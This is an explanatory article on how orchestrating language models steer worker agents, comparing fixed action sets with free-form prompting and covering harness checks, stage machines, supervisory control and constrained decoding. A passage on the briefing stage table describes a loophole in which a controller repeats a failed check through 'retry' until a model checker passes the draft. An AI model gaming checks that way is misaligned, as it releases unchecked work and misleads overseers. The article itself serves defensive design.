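# Fixed action sets and free-form prompting in language models that direct other agents

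## Controllers, worker agents and two ways to steer them

Some AI systems combine several language models, one of which, the controller, directs the rest. Many papers call it an orchestrator or coordinator. The controller reads the task and the results so far and outputs the next step, which may be an assignment for another model, a second attempt at a failed step, or the end of the run. A worker agent is a model or program that does the work the controller assigns. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes such a system for a mine's operations centre. A dispatcher types a question in ordinary language, and the controller breaks it into parts, sends them to specialist agents, and combines their replies into one answer, without doing any analysis of its own.

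Developers can let a controller steer its workers in two broad ways. They can give it a fixed list of operations and have ordinary code check and log each one it picks, or they can let it write to the workers in its own words, which is called free-form prompting. Free-form prompting lets the controller fit its instructions to each case instead of limiting it to operations its developers thought of, but somebody then has to read those instructions to learn what it did.

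### Function calls and the harness

A function call is a structured output that names one predefined operation and fills in its arguments. Take a controller that can send a researcher to look something up. Its developer declares the operation with a schema, a machine-checkable description of the arguments a call may carry:

```json
{
  "name": "ask_researcher",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
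    "properties": {
      "task":  {"enum": ["find_source", "update_figure", "find_opposing_view"]},
      "claim": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
    },
    "required": ["task", "claim"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

To get a source for claim 4 of a draft, the controller outputs:

```json
{"name": "ask_researcher", "arguments": {"task": "find_source", "claim": 4}}
```

A call fails the check if it names another task or adds an extra field. The check covers only the call's form, so the call above would be valid even if claim 4 already had a good source and claim 5 were the doubtful one.

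The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract: developers specify the operations and the shape of their inputs, the model emits a request, and the application carries it out (for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do). The code that does this belongs to the harness, which Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define as all the code that executes between model calls. Between one output of a controller and the next, a harness of the restrictive kind goes through these steps:

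1. It parses the output and finds the name and arguments of the call.
2. It compares the name with the list of permitted calls and the arguments with the schema, and rejects whatever does not match.
3. It runs the operation, which for a controller usually means sending a prompt to a worker agent and waiting.
4. It appends the call, its arguments and the result to the trace, the ordered record of the run.
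5. It builds the next prompt, with the new result in it, and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a call, or when the harness stops it, for example at a step limit.

Because of step 2, what the controller requests can differ from what happens. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) bases its formalism on this difference, separating the action an agent proposes from the action the system admits for execution. The system can approve, revise, block or escalate a proposal, and it records how each decision was made.

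The harness also greatly affects token use and performance. Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements in which the same model used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per solved task in one coding harness as in another. In other measurements they cite, the ranking of models reversed when the harness changed. Any result for a model as controller therefore applies to that model in a particular harness.

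### History: from parsed text to native calls

The earliest calls were plain text. In ReAct, a prompting method from Yao and colleagues (2023), the model writes some reasoning and then names an action. A program extracts the action from the text, runs it and returns the result to the model for another round. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, credit ReAct with the reason-and-act loop that has since become the standard way to build an agent. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) lists ReAct and HuggingGPT, also from 2023, among the systems that let a model call a fixed library of tools over several steps, so fixed action sets are about as old as the loop. Extracting the action was fragile, because the parser could fail if the model worded a line differently.

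Model providers then trained their models to emit calls in a set syntax, which is known as "native" function calling. At first, the arguments were not guaranteed to match the schema. In 2024 OpenAI added a strict mode that guarantees a match, provided the schema uses only a supported subset of the schema language. Anthropic now regards writing a pattern to extract a decision from model output as a sign that the decision should have been a tool call.

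More recently, the list of actions has become less fixed. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic proposed, an application can query a server at run time for the tools it offers. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, contrasts this with a shopping assistant that has three hard-coded functions. Because its functions are fixed, the assistant adapts poorly to new kinds of request but is easier to secure.

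### Four designs, in order of freedom

In a **fixed script**, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the model works only inside them, so no model acts as controller. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering essay from 2024, calls such systems workflows and reserves the word agents for systems in which the model directs its own process. Qi and colleagues argue for the script with the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages every time, while a model in charge may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. They offer this as an illustration and give no failure rate. But if a model gets each control decision right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a hundred decisions in a row right in only about 37% of runs. Qi and colleagues also grant that exploratory work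 without known stages may go better with a model in charge.

A controller can steer agents by choosing from a fixed action set, which is the list of function calls it may make in a given state. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), the set has five actions: respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify and stop. The controller picks only the kind of step that comes next, though other parts of the system may reason at length or write the arguments for a tool. Because the model determines how long a run lasts, the harness needs a step limit. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some authors call a multi-agent system autonomous precisely when a model determines the number of model calls, and by that definition a controller with five actions is as autonomous as one with no fixed set.

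**A named call can contain free text.** With a one-line change to the schema above, `task` could accept any string instead of three fixed values, and the controller could send the researcher any message. Prakash's shopping assistant partly works this way, since the model writes the question in its call for clarification. The list still limits which worker gets a message, but no longer limits what the message asks for.

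**Free-form instructions or code.** The controller in *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) sets an intermediate goal, breaks it into subtasks with dependencies between them, assigns each subtask to a worker, and then decides whether to start another round. Developers supply the pool of workers, and the controller composes the plan. This differs only slightly from choosing a fixed action and writing free text in its argument. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes an example tool named `code_exec` whose input is arbitrary Python. The tool is formally one entry in a fixed list, but only the environment in which the code runs really limits what it can do. The number of tools on a list therefore says little about how restricted a controller is without an examination of what their arguments allow.

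In addition to these four, there is the prompt-steered script, a procedure that the developer writes into the prompt, such as "research first, then write, then check, and never release an unchecked draft." It can have the same wording as a fixed script, but it constrains the system only as far as the model follows it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that developers give to agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

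How well a model follows the rules in its prompt depends on the questions it receives. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested an agent that writes investment briefings on Korean companies. Its rules forbade buy or sell language and the leaking of internal identifiers. Both conditions used the same model with those rules in its prompt, but in one, code also checked each answer and replaced any that failed with one built from a template. Each condition had 120 runs, 30 of which contained a question meant to provoke a breach. With the prompt alone, a breach reached the reader in all 30 of those runs and in none of the other 90. With the code in place, no breaches reached the reader. The rules governed the wording of answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a model keeps to an order of steps.

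### A briefing with three workers

Consider a controller that has to produce a short briefing on a company. It has a researcher, a writer and a checker to work with, and seven actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ask_researcher` | The researcher looks for material on a claim |
| `ask_writer` | The writer drafts the briefing or revises part of it |
| `ask_checker` | The checker compares the claims in the draft with their sources |
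| `retry` | The harness repeats the last worker call |
| `ask_human` | The run pauses until a person answers |
| `accept` | The current draft becomes the finished briefing |
| `stop` | The run ends, with or without an accepted draft |

These seven are all the actions the controller can take, but the action set at a given moment can be smaller. For example, a harness can withhold `ask_checker` until the writer has delivered a draft, since there is nothing to check before then.

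Suppose claim 4 of the draft is that the company's revenue rose by 14%. Midway through a run, the checker reports that the cited press release gives that figure for one division only.

Under the fixed action set, `accept` is unavailable because the draft has failed its check. The controller outputs the call shown earlier, `ask_researcher` with the task `find_source` and the claim number 4. The harness validates the call, writes a line to the trace, and sends the researcher the developers' prewritten instruction to find a source that supports the claim and return the passage. The controller could also have picked `ask_writer` or `ask_human`. It samples its choice from a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so it may choose differently the next time it is in the same state. Whichever call it makes, the trace shows the choice as one name from a short list.

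Under free-form prompting, the controller tells the researcher that the 14% belongs to a single division, that the annual report should have the group figure, and that the half-year number will do if the report is not out yet. It then tells the writer to put "strong growth" in the meantime. These instructions are better than the prewritten message in that they pass on what the checker found, so the researcher does not have to find it out again. But accepting the half-year number lowers the standard of evidence, and "strong growth" leaves an unsupported claim in the draft. Code could not catch either decision because neither is in a field that it could test. An auditor would have to notice them while reading the messages.

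### Repeatable, auditable, correct

Arguments for restricted controllers often conflate repeatability, auditability and correctness. A process is repeatable if it runs the same way again, auditable if an outsider can establish what happened, and correct if its result is right. The usual test of repeatability is replay, which means running a case again under stated conditions and comparing the new trace with the stored one.

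A briefing system that always trusts the first press release it finds will repeat its runs perfectly, even if the figure it reports is wrong. If it keeps no trace, nobody outside can tell where the figure came from. Ahn and Kim's results also show that an agent can have one of these properties without the others. In a further test, they ran three models on 30 questions, three times each. All 270 runs passed the check that the trace was complete, but the three repeats reached the same overall verdict in only 82.2% of the model–question pairs, and 72 runs failed at least one check on the answer. Passing the answer checks meant only that the answer followed the rules set for it, since Ahn and Kim did not test whether the underlying claims were true or the briefings were any good.

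Auditability also doesn't prevent consistent errors, though it can help people find them. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to grade the risk of production incidents, and its quality team approved every grade because each looked plausible. The reviewers saw that one site never got a "high" only when they compared several months of results. The tool had learned from a sterile plant and this site did packaging, so the words the tool relied on were missing.

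Regulated work requires the first two properties because an inspector has to know that the process a company tested is the one it runs, and be able to reconstruct a case afterwards. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI for the European rules on medicines manufacturing, covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, so it would exclude language models from critical applications. That exclusion may not last. In mid-2026 the European Medicines Agency held a workshop, announced in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, to ask experts whether guardrails could make such models acceptable and whether current ones adequately address auditability and traceability. *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement to December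 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category of system.

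## The controller as a policy over a finite set of actions

A controller fits the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards). In this model, an agent in some state takes one of the actions available there and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A fixed action set limits which actions are available, and the controller's policy determines which one it takes.

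### States, actions and rewards

For a controller, the state $s$ is the task $q$ plus the transcript so far. Midway through the briefing run, the state includes the company's name, the draft, and the checker's report that the 14% belongs to one division. $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to action $a$. After the failed check, the policy might assign 0.7 to `ask_researcher`, 0.2 to `ask_writer` and 0.1 to `ask_human`. It assigns 0 to `accept`, which is not in $A(s)$ at that point.

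Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, develop this into a model of a whole run. After $k$ calls, which have produced the replies $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the controller either stops or chooses a worker $j$ and a set $E$ of earlier replies for that worker to read:

$$A(s) = \{(j, E) : j \in \{1, \dots, M\},\ E \subseteq \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}\} \cup \{\text{stop}\}$$

With $M$ workers this makes $M \cdot 2^k + 1$ actions, so a controller with three workers has 4 actions at the start and 49 after four calls. The controller writes nothing, but it can still pass information on. In the briefing example, the prewritten instruction to the researcher didn't include the checker's findings. With Liu and Xiong's actions, the controller could have given the researcher the checker's report to read.

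The worker's reply is a separate step, which the worker samples from a policy of its own, $\pi^j(y \mid q, E)$. The probability of a trace is therefore a product with one factor for each choice by the controller and one for each reply:

$$P(\text{trace} \mid q) = \pi(\text{stop} \mid s_{\text{last}}) \prod_{k} \pi(j_k, E_k \mid s_k)\; \pi^{j_k}(y_k \mid q, E_k)$$

When the controller stops, the result receives a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. Each call to worker $j$ has a cost $c_j$, and the objective is to maximise the expected value of $R - \lambda \sum c_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to cost. If $\lambda c_j = 0.02$ for every worker, a run with five calls scores 0.9 when the result is perfect and −0.1 when it is worthless.

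The state has to include the transcript because the value of an action depends on what came before it. Liu and Xiong tested their method on documents in which the relevant passage was mixed in with dozens of others. On the question-answering and mathematics tasks, calling the analyst alone lowered accuracy, but calling it immediately after the evidence finder raised it. The controller in these experiments was a small neural network, not a language model. It received a numerical summary of the task and a few facts about the run instead of the full transcript, so its policy could depend only on differences captured in those inputs.

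*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formal model for a language model that directs other models and tools. The environment has a state that the controller cannot see, and the paper treats a worker's reply as an observation of that environment, not as a step with its own policy. This changes little for the controller, whose policy still depends on the task and the transcript. The actions differ more, because the controller picks a tool and also writes its parameters.

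The aims differ too. Su and colleagues give each action a cost, a delay and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it suits the user, who may, for example, prefer a local search to a web search for privacy. The controller should get the right answer while keeping cost and delay low and the match with the user's preferences high. Their training reward combines these aims, with weights that vary by user, for runs that solve the task, and is zero for all other runs. A controller trained this way gains nothing by giving up early on a task it can't solve, whereas under Liu and Xiong's objective every wasted call lowers the score.

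### Counting the possibilities

A free-form controller fits the same notation if a whole string counts as one action. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which actions and observations are both text. Its overall policy combines the language model's policy with that of the scaffold, another word for the harness, so a new harness means a new policy even if the model stays the same. The language model generates a string $a$ one token at a time, and the probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

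$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The controller in the briefing example has seven actions. Over five steps, these give $7^5 = 16{,}807$ sequences, or 9,331 runs if `stop` ends a run immediately. A single instruction of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $2^{50}$ sensible instructions, or about $10^{15}$.

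Both numbers are finite, so strict finiteness does not distinguish the two kinds of controller. In practice, the difference is that developers can go through a short list in advance, decide what each entry should do and write a test for it. Sometimes they can even go through every possible plan for a whole run. In Liu and Xiong's experiments, rules about which roles were available at each point left 2,016 possible plans for question answering and mathematics and 432 for coding. The method estimated a score for each plan from 6,400 recorded runs.

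These counts cover only the controller's choices. The workers reply in text, so even a controller with seven actions can be in an enormous number of states. Liu and Xiong assume for their proofs that the set of possible replies is finite, but it is too large to list. Developers can therefore check what each action does, but not which action the controller will pick in every state.

### Listed and effective action sets

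The controller also has more than seven possible calls, because `ask_researcher` takes one of three tasks and a claim number. The schema shown earlier sets no maximum for that number, so there are infinitely many valid calls. If the harness caps it at ten and the other six actions take no arguments, the controller has 36 calls to choose from and about 60 million possible sequences of five. The larger number of calls does little harm, because code can still check whether the draft has a claim with that number.

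A free-text argument enlarges the set of possible actions even more. The listed action set contains the operations that the harness accepts by name, while the effective action set contains everything the controller can do through them. If `task` accepts any string, the list still has seven entries, but the effective set includes all $10^{250}$ messages of 50 tokens, and longer ones too. A shell command also enlarges the effective set, and it needs no worker to interpret it. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a family of designs in which the controller typically has only three types of action: acting on the environment directly, delegating a subtask, or finishing. But direct actions can include shell commands and code edits, so the first type alone can cover almost anything a programmer could do on that machine.

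*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) deals with the same problem in a monitor for agents that call tools. The set of possible events may be infinite because their fields can hold unbounded values, so the monitor translates the raw events into a simpler record of actions and applies its rules to that record. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, keep their model finite in a similar way. Their model can represent the class of an email but not its content. Such simplifications make proofs possible, but the proofs cover only what the simplified record contains. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that their harness would not stop a permitted call that carries a secret in its arguments.

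The two sets coincide more closely when the controller can only choose from a fixed list. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), language models play cooperative games by picking from a lettered menu of prepared behaviours. A letter cannot contain a hidden instruction. However, someone has to prepare every behaviour beforehand, including those needed only once.

### Varying the actions by stage

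So far $A(s)$ could be different for every transcript, which is too many cases to write down. Developers can group transcripts into a few stages and set the allowed actions for each. They usually do this with a finite state machine, which *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) writes as $(S, \Sigma, \delta, s_0, F)$. Here $S$ is the set of stages, $\Sigma$ the set of inputs, $s_0$ the starting stage and $F$ the set of final stages. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next stage for each combination of stage and input.

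For the briefing, the inputs are the controller's calls and the workers' results, and the machine could look like this:

| Stage | Worker calls and `accept` | What leads to another stage |
|---|---|---|
| No draft (start) | `ask_researcher`, `ask_writer` | The writer delivers a draft → Unchecked |
| Unchecked | `ask_researcher`, `ask_writer`, `ask_checker` | The check passes → Passed; it fails → Failed |
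| Failed | `ask_researcher`, `ask_writer` | The writer delivers a revision → Unchecked |
| Passed | `ask_writer`, `accept` | The writer delivers a revision → Unchecked; `accept` → Accepted |
| Accepted | none | |

In the first four stages, the controller can choose `ask_human` or `stop`, and it can choose `retry` after any worker call. The run ends when it reaches Accepted or the controller stops. Under the rules in the table, the controller can never release an unchecked draft, because `accept` is available only in Passed, a draft reaches Passed only through a successful check, and every revision returns it to Unchecked. This holds for any policy, provided that the harness follows the table and records the checker's verdicts correctly.

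The table also contains a loophole. In Failed, `ask_checker` is missing because the draft has not changed since its last check, but `retry` repeats the last worker call, which right after a failed check is the call to the checker. If the checker is a language model, it may pass the same draft on a second try, so a controller could repeat the check until the draft passes, using only actions on its list. To prevent this, developers would have to withhold `retry` in Failed or allow it only after technical errors.

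Shin and colleagues point out that deterministic transitions make a workflow reproducible but limit how far it can adapt. When the controller is a language model, the workflow is less reproducible than this suggests. The same inputs always lead through the same stages, but the inputs may differ between runs because the controller samples its calls and the workers' replies vary.

A state machine of this kind specifies which actions are allowed but not which one the controller picks. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, treat these as separate design choices. A control graph specifies the permitted delegations and handoffs, and a routing rule selects among them using the trace and the remaining budget. In the notation above, the graph determines $A(s)$ and the routing rule is $\pi$. Developers can therefore replace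 the model behind $\pi$ without proving again that no unchecked draft gets out.

### Workers as actions that last many steps

`ask_researcher` is one action for the controller, but the researcher may run twenty searches before it replies. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the decision process to cover actions like this, which they call options. An option has three parts:

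- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy $\pi$, which selects the smaller actions while it runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability that it ends in each state.

One of their examples is opening a door. A robot can start this option only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. Single actions count as options that last one step, so an agent can choose among short and long actions with one policy. In the briefing, the initiation set of `ask_checker` contains the states with an unchecked draft, its policy is how the checker works, and the option ends when the checker returns a verdict. The initiation sets together determine which options are available in a state, as $A(s)$ does.

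An option whose termination depends only on the current state cannot impose a time limit on a worker, because it cannot take account of how long it has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose decisions depend on everything that has happened since they began. They also show that an agent can do better than its plan by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. The harness described earlier cannot do this because it sends a prompt and waits for the worker to finish.

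*LAGO* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a worker agent as an option with four parts: a specification of its role, tools and limits; a policy; a termination condition; and a verifier that checks whether the result is valid. Its controller can reuse a worker from a library or create a new one. The list of options is finite at any moment, but it can grow, so a review before deployment would not cover workers created later.

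*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies a limit to the comparison with options. Options are usually predefined, whereas worker agents communicate, call tools and return summaries. The summaries matter most here, because the robot can see whether the door is open when its option ends, but the controller has only the researcher's summary, which may be wrong or leave out something important.

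### Events that a harness cannot block

A harness can refuse a call to the checker, but it cannot choose the verdict once the checker is running. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) founded a theory that accounts for such limits. The theory concerns processes that move from one event to the next, such as machines in a factory, and a supervisor that has to keep them within given rules. In their 1989 survey of the theory, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham explain that the supervisor can block some events but not others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a message. After each event, the supervisor specifies which events may come next, and it must always include the ones it cannot block.

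In the briefing system, the harness is the supervisor, and the controller is part of the process it supervises. The controller's calls are controllable events, and replies from workers and humans are uncontrollable. The harness limits which calls the controller can make, and the controller chooses among them.

The theory gives an exact test of which rules a supervisor can enforce. Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that can occur, $K$ the set of sequences that a rule permits, $\overline{K}$ the set of all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. The rule is enforceable without blocking anything it permits only if

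$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

A rule is enforceable only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. "The controller never accepts an unchecked draft" passes this test because the harness can block `accept`. "No check ever fails" does not pass, because a permitted sequence can end with a call to the checker, which may then return a failure. Ramadge and Wonham show that a rule that fails the test always has a largest enforceable part. For "No check ever fails", that part consists of the runs that never call the checker, and under the table above none of those runs can produce an accepted briefing.

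A supervisor often has to act well before the event it must prevent. In an example from the 1989 survey, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of one-way doors and must never be in the same room. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's doors. It must also leave both animals a way back to their starting rooms. The solution is to shut each animal in its starting room as soon as the other leaves its own.

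Gu and Zhu found a similar need to plan ahead in an agent that releases software. An incident can freeze all releases after a rollout has started, when the harness can no longer refuse the call that started the rollout. They show that deployment is safe only if there is a later step that the harness can still refuse, so they split the rollout into two phases. Their model is a Petri net, in which actions consume and produce marks that stand for things like approvals or units of budget. A deployment uses up an approval, so the agent cannot use the same one twice. A finite state machine could also count approvals, but only up to a maximum fixed in advance.

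In the classical theory, a blocked event in a factory simply does not happen, but a language model that receives a refusal may propose the same call again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. If a controller proposes `accept` with probability 0.8 after a failed check and the refusals do not change its behaviour, it needs five attempts on average to produce a permitted call. Gu and Zhu prove that, because of such repeated attempts, the safe harness with the fewest restrictions can be arbitrarily less efficient than a stricter one. In their example, the tests and the security scan can run in either order, but the agent may ask to deploy after the tests but before the scan. If the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%, it is more efficient to refuse the tests until the scan has run. That figure depends on an estimate of the agent's behaviour. A bad estimate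 would make the harness less efficient but not less safe, since the stricter version only removes actions from a set that was already safe.

### Random choices and wrong choices

A controller's choices can be unpredictable even when its list of actions is short. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9 at each of five steps, the controller takes the most likely action at all five in 59% of runs ($0.9^5$), even if the workers always reply the same way.

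A controller can still choose badly when its sampling isn't random. Su and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its output, to zero and gave several controllers the same list of tools and models. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, ranged from 19.7% to 37.1%. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter, but only 21.2% when it could also delegate to other models, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker model. Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-5, relied heavily on GPT-5 and scored 30.6%. The best score came from a version of Qwen3-8B that Su and colleagues had trained as a controller. They attribute GPT-5's drop to its bias in choosing models, but the controllers also wrote the parameters of their calls, so some of the differences in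 score may come from those parameters rather than the choice of tool.

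## How the restriction is enforced at run time

The stage table keeps unchecked drafts from reaching readers only if the harness applies it to every call. The harness also needs a rule for handling calls that fail a test.

### One call, from output to result

This sketch of a harness step extends the loop described earlier with a check against the current stage, a check of the worker's result, and a limit on attempts.

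```python
def next_step(state, max_attempts=3):
    for attempt in range(max_attempts):
        output = controller(state)
        call, error = parse(output)
        error = error or check_schema(call) or check_stage(call, state)
        trace.append((output, call, error))
        if not error:
            result = run(call)
            error = check_result(call, result)
            trace.append((call, result, error))
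            if not error:
                return result
        state.add_message(error)   # the controller sees what went wrong
    return hand_over_to_human(state)
```

Suppose again that the checker has rejected claim 4 and the controller outputs `ask_researcher` with the task `find_source`. The call passes `parse` and `check_schema`. `check_stage` then tests whether the draft has a claim 4, since that depends on the run, and whether the stage Failed allows the call. The researcher receives the task only after the call passes all three checks. The harness records both accepted and rejected calls, because a controller that tried `accept` twice before asking for a source behaved differently from one that asked at once.

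Parsing can fail without producing an error. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, ran the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behind software that converts its output into calls. In the documented configuration, the software was set up to detect calls in a different wrapping from the one the model used, so it reported none. The model scored 0.00 on a benchmark of simple Python function calls, but 0.96 with a matching prompt template and parser. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. If a controller ran behind such a mismatch, its trace would look as if the model had declined to act on every turn. Wang and Sang therefore recommend sending a test request with a known call through the whole system before trusting a count of zero.

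Schemas can also limit argument values. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026), a model can tilt an electron microscope's stage by at most 80 degrees in either direction. When a user asked for 95 degrees, the model output a call with that value, but the server returned an error with the field's name and limit, and sent nothing to the instrument software. The server also refuses operations that the connected instrument does not support. The evidence so far comes from a simulator.

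The worker's reply also needs a check because the next stage depends on it. If the checker replied that the draft looks mostly fine, the harness could not determine whether to move to Passed or Failed. Developers can require a verdict of `pass` or `fail` with a list of claim numbers, and treat any other reply as an error. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies schemas to tool results in an agent that handles untrusted data, so that a compromised tool cannot return a value with an unexpected structure.

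In Ahn and Kim's 270 runs of their investment-briefing agent, one request to a model provider failed, the parser could not read two replies, and 33 replies parsed but broke the rules for a structured answer. In these 36 cases, the harness used its template instead of asking the model again.

A retry helps only if something changes between attempts. Wang and Sang found 23 programming problems on which the model Llama-3.1-8B called a tool that did not exist. When they reran those problems with the same settings, the model again called a nonexistent tool on every one. They had set the temperature to zero, so this is close to the worst case for a plain retry.

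The sketch above adds the error message to the controller's input before each new attempt, which makes a different call more likely. In the microscope test, the model reported the error to the user and proposed an angle within range. A harness that ran such a proposal automatically would tilt the stage to an angle nobody requested. Error messages steer a controller towards a call that passes the check, which may not be a call that completes the task correctly. This is a reason to stop after a few attempts and hand the run to a person.

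### Three ways to get an action from a language model

The sketch lets the model write any text and checks it afterwards. Two other methods use the model's token probabilities to rule out forbidden calls from the start. The methods can produce different choices from the same model in the same state.

Suppose the briefing controller has used up its budget of worker calls, so that only `stop` and `ask_human` are allowed. The model's probabilities still cover all seven actions. It gives the single token `stop` a probability of 0.2. The name `ask_human` takes two tokens, `ask` with probability 0.3 and then `_human` with probability 0.1, so its total probability is 0.03. The other three actions that begin with `ask` (`ask_researcher`, `ask_writer` and `ask_checker`) share 0.27, and the remaining 0.5 goes to other beginnings, such as `retry`.

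**Parsing and retrying.** The harness can discard a forbidden action and sample again from the same prompt. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this method, called rejection sampling, as common. It keeps the ratio between the allowed actions at 0.2 to 0.03, so `stop` makes up 87% of accepted actions. But each attempt has only a 0.23 probability of producing an allowed action, so the harness needs 4.3 attempts on average. With a limit of three attempts, it gets no allowed action in 46% of cases ($0.77^3$). Adding an error message raises the chance of success but also changes the prompt, so the ratio no longer holds.

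**Scoring.** The harness can instead compute the probability of each allowed action and divide by their sum:

$$P(\texttt{stop} \mid \text{allowed}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.2}{0.23} \approx 0.87$$

This gives the same distribution without any failed attempts. It requires access to the model's probabilities and a list short enough to score. Scoring the list is easy with two actions and still practical with the 36 calls counted earlier, but impossible once an argument can hold free text.

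In **masking**, software assigns zero probability to every token that could not continue an allowed call and rescales the other probabilities before the model picks each token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a parser reads the unfinished output and returns the tokens that may come next. Here only `stop` and `ask` are allowed as the first token, so their probabilities rise from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. After `ask`, only `_human` is allowed, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1, and the controller now asks a human 60% of the time.

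| Method | `stop` | `ask_human` |
|---|---|---|
| Parse, and retry from the same prompt | 87% | 13% |
| Score each allowed action | 87% | 13% |
| Mask token by token | 40% | 60% |

Under masking, `ask` keeps its full probability of 0.3, although nine tenths of that belonged to actions that are no longer available. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this distortion to committing to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are forbidden. At temperature zero, masking always yields `ask_human`, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, while scoring always yields `stop`, because 0.2 is more than 0.03. In this example the distortion mainly wastes some of a person's time, but masking does not inherently favour the more cautious action.

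According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), work on grammar-aligned decoding was the first to name this problem and to offer a correction, an algorithm called ASAp. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from that work. A grammar allows the string 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. A model that assigns every string equal probability should produce 00000 once in 17 times. Under masking it does so half the time, because it is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and 00000 is the only allowed string that starts with 0.

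The exact correction multiplies the probability of each token $w$ by the chance that the model would go on to finish an allowed output:

$$\pi_{\text{corrected}}(w \mid s) \propto \pi(w \mid s)\, P(\text{allowed output} \mid s, w)$$

For `stop` that chance is 1 and for `ask` it is 0.1, which gives 0.2 against 0.03 and restores the 87%. With a short action list, the harness can calculate these factors exactly and get the same result as scoring. For a programming language or a large schema, it has to estimate them. ASAp estimates them by drawing samples and removing the probability of beginnings that turned out to be invalid. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, their method diverged from the correct distribution about a fifth to a quarter as much as masking did. It took at most 1.25 times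 as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it, rewarding complete outputs.

Developers of controllers can often avoid the problem with less work. If every action name is a single token, masking and scoring give the same result. The distortion also shrinks when the model assigns little probability to forbidden actions, so listing the available actions in the prompt helps even though the mask already blocks all others.

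It is less clear that the corrected distribution is the right target. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the ratio between any two allowed outputs the same as in the unrestricted model. In the briefing example, those ratios come from a model that gave the three worker calls a combined probability of 0.27. That could mean the draft needed more information, in which case asking a human is a closer substitute for those calls than stopping. Neither 87% nor 60% is evidence about which action is better, since the correction only prevents the spelling of action names from determining the choice.

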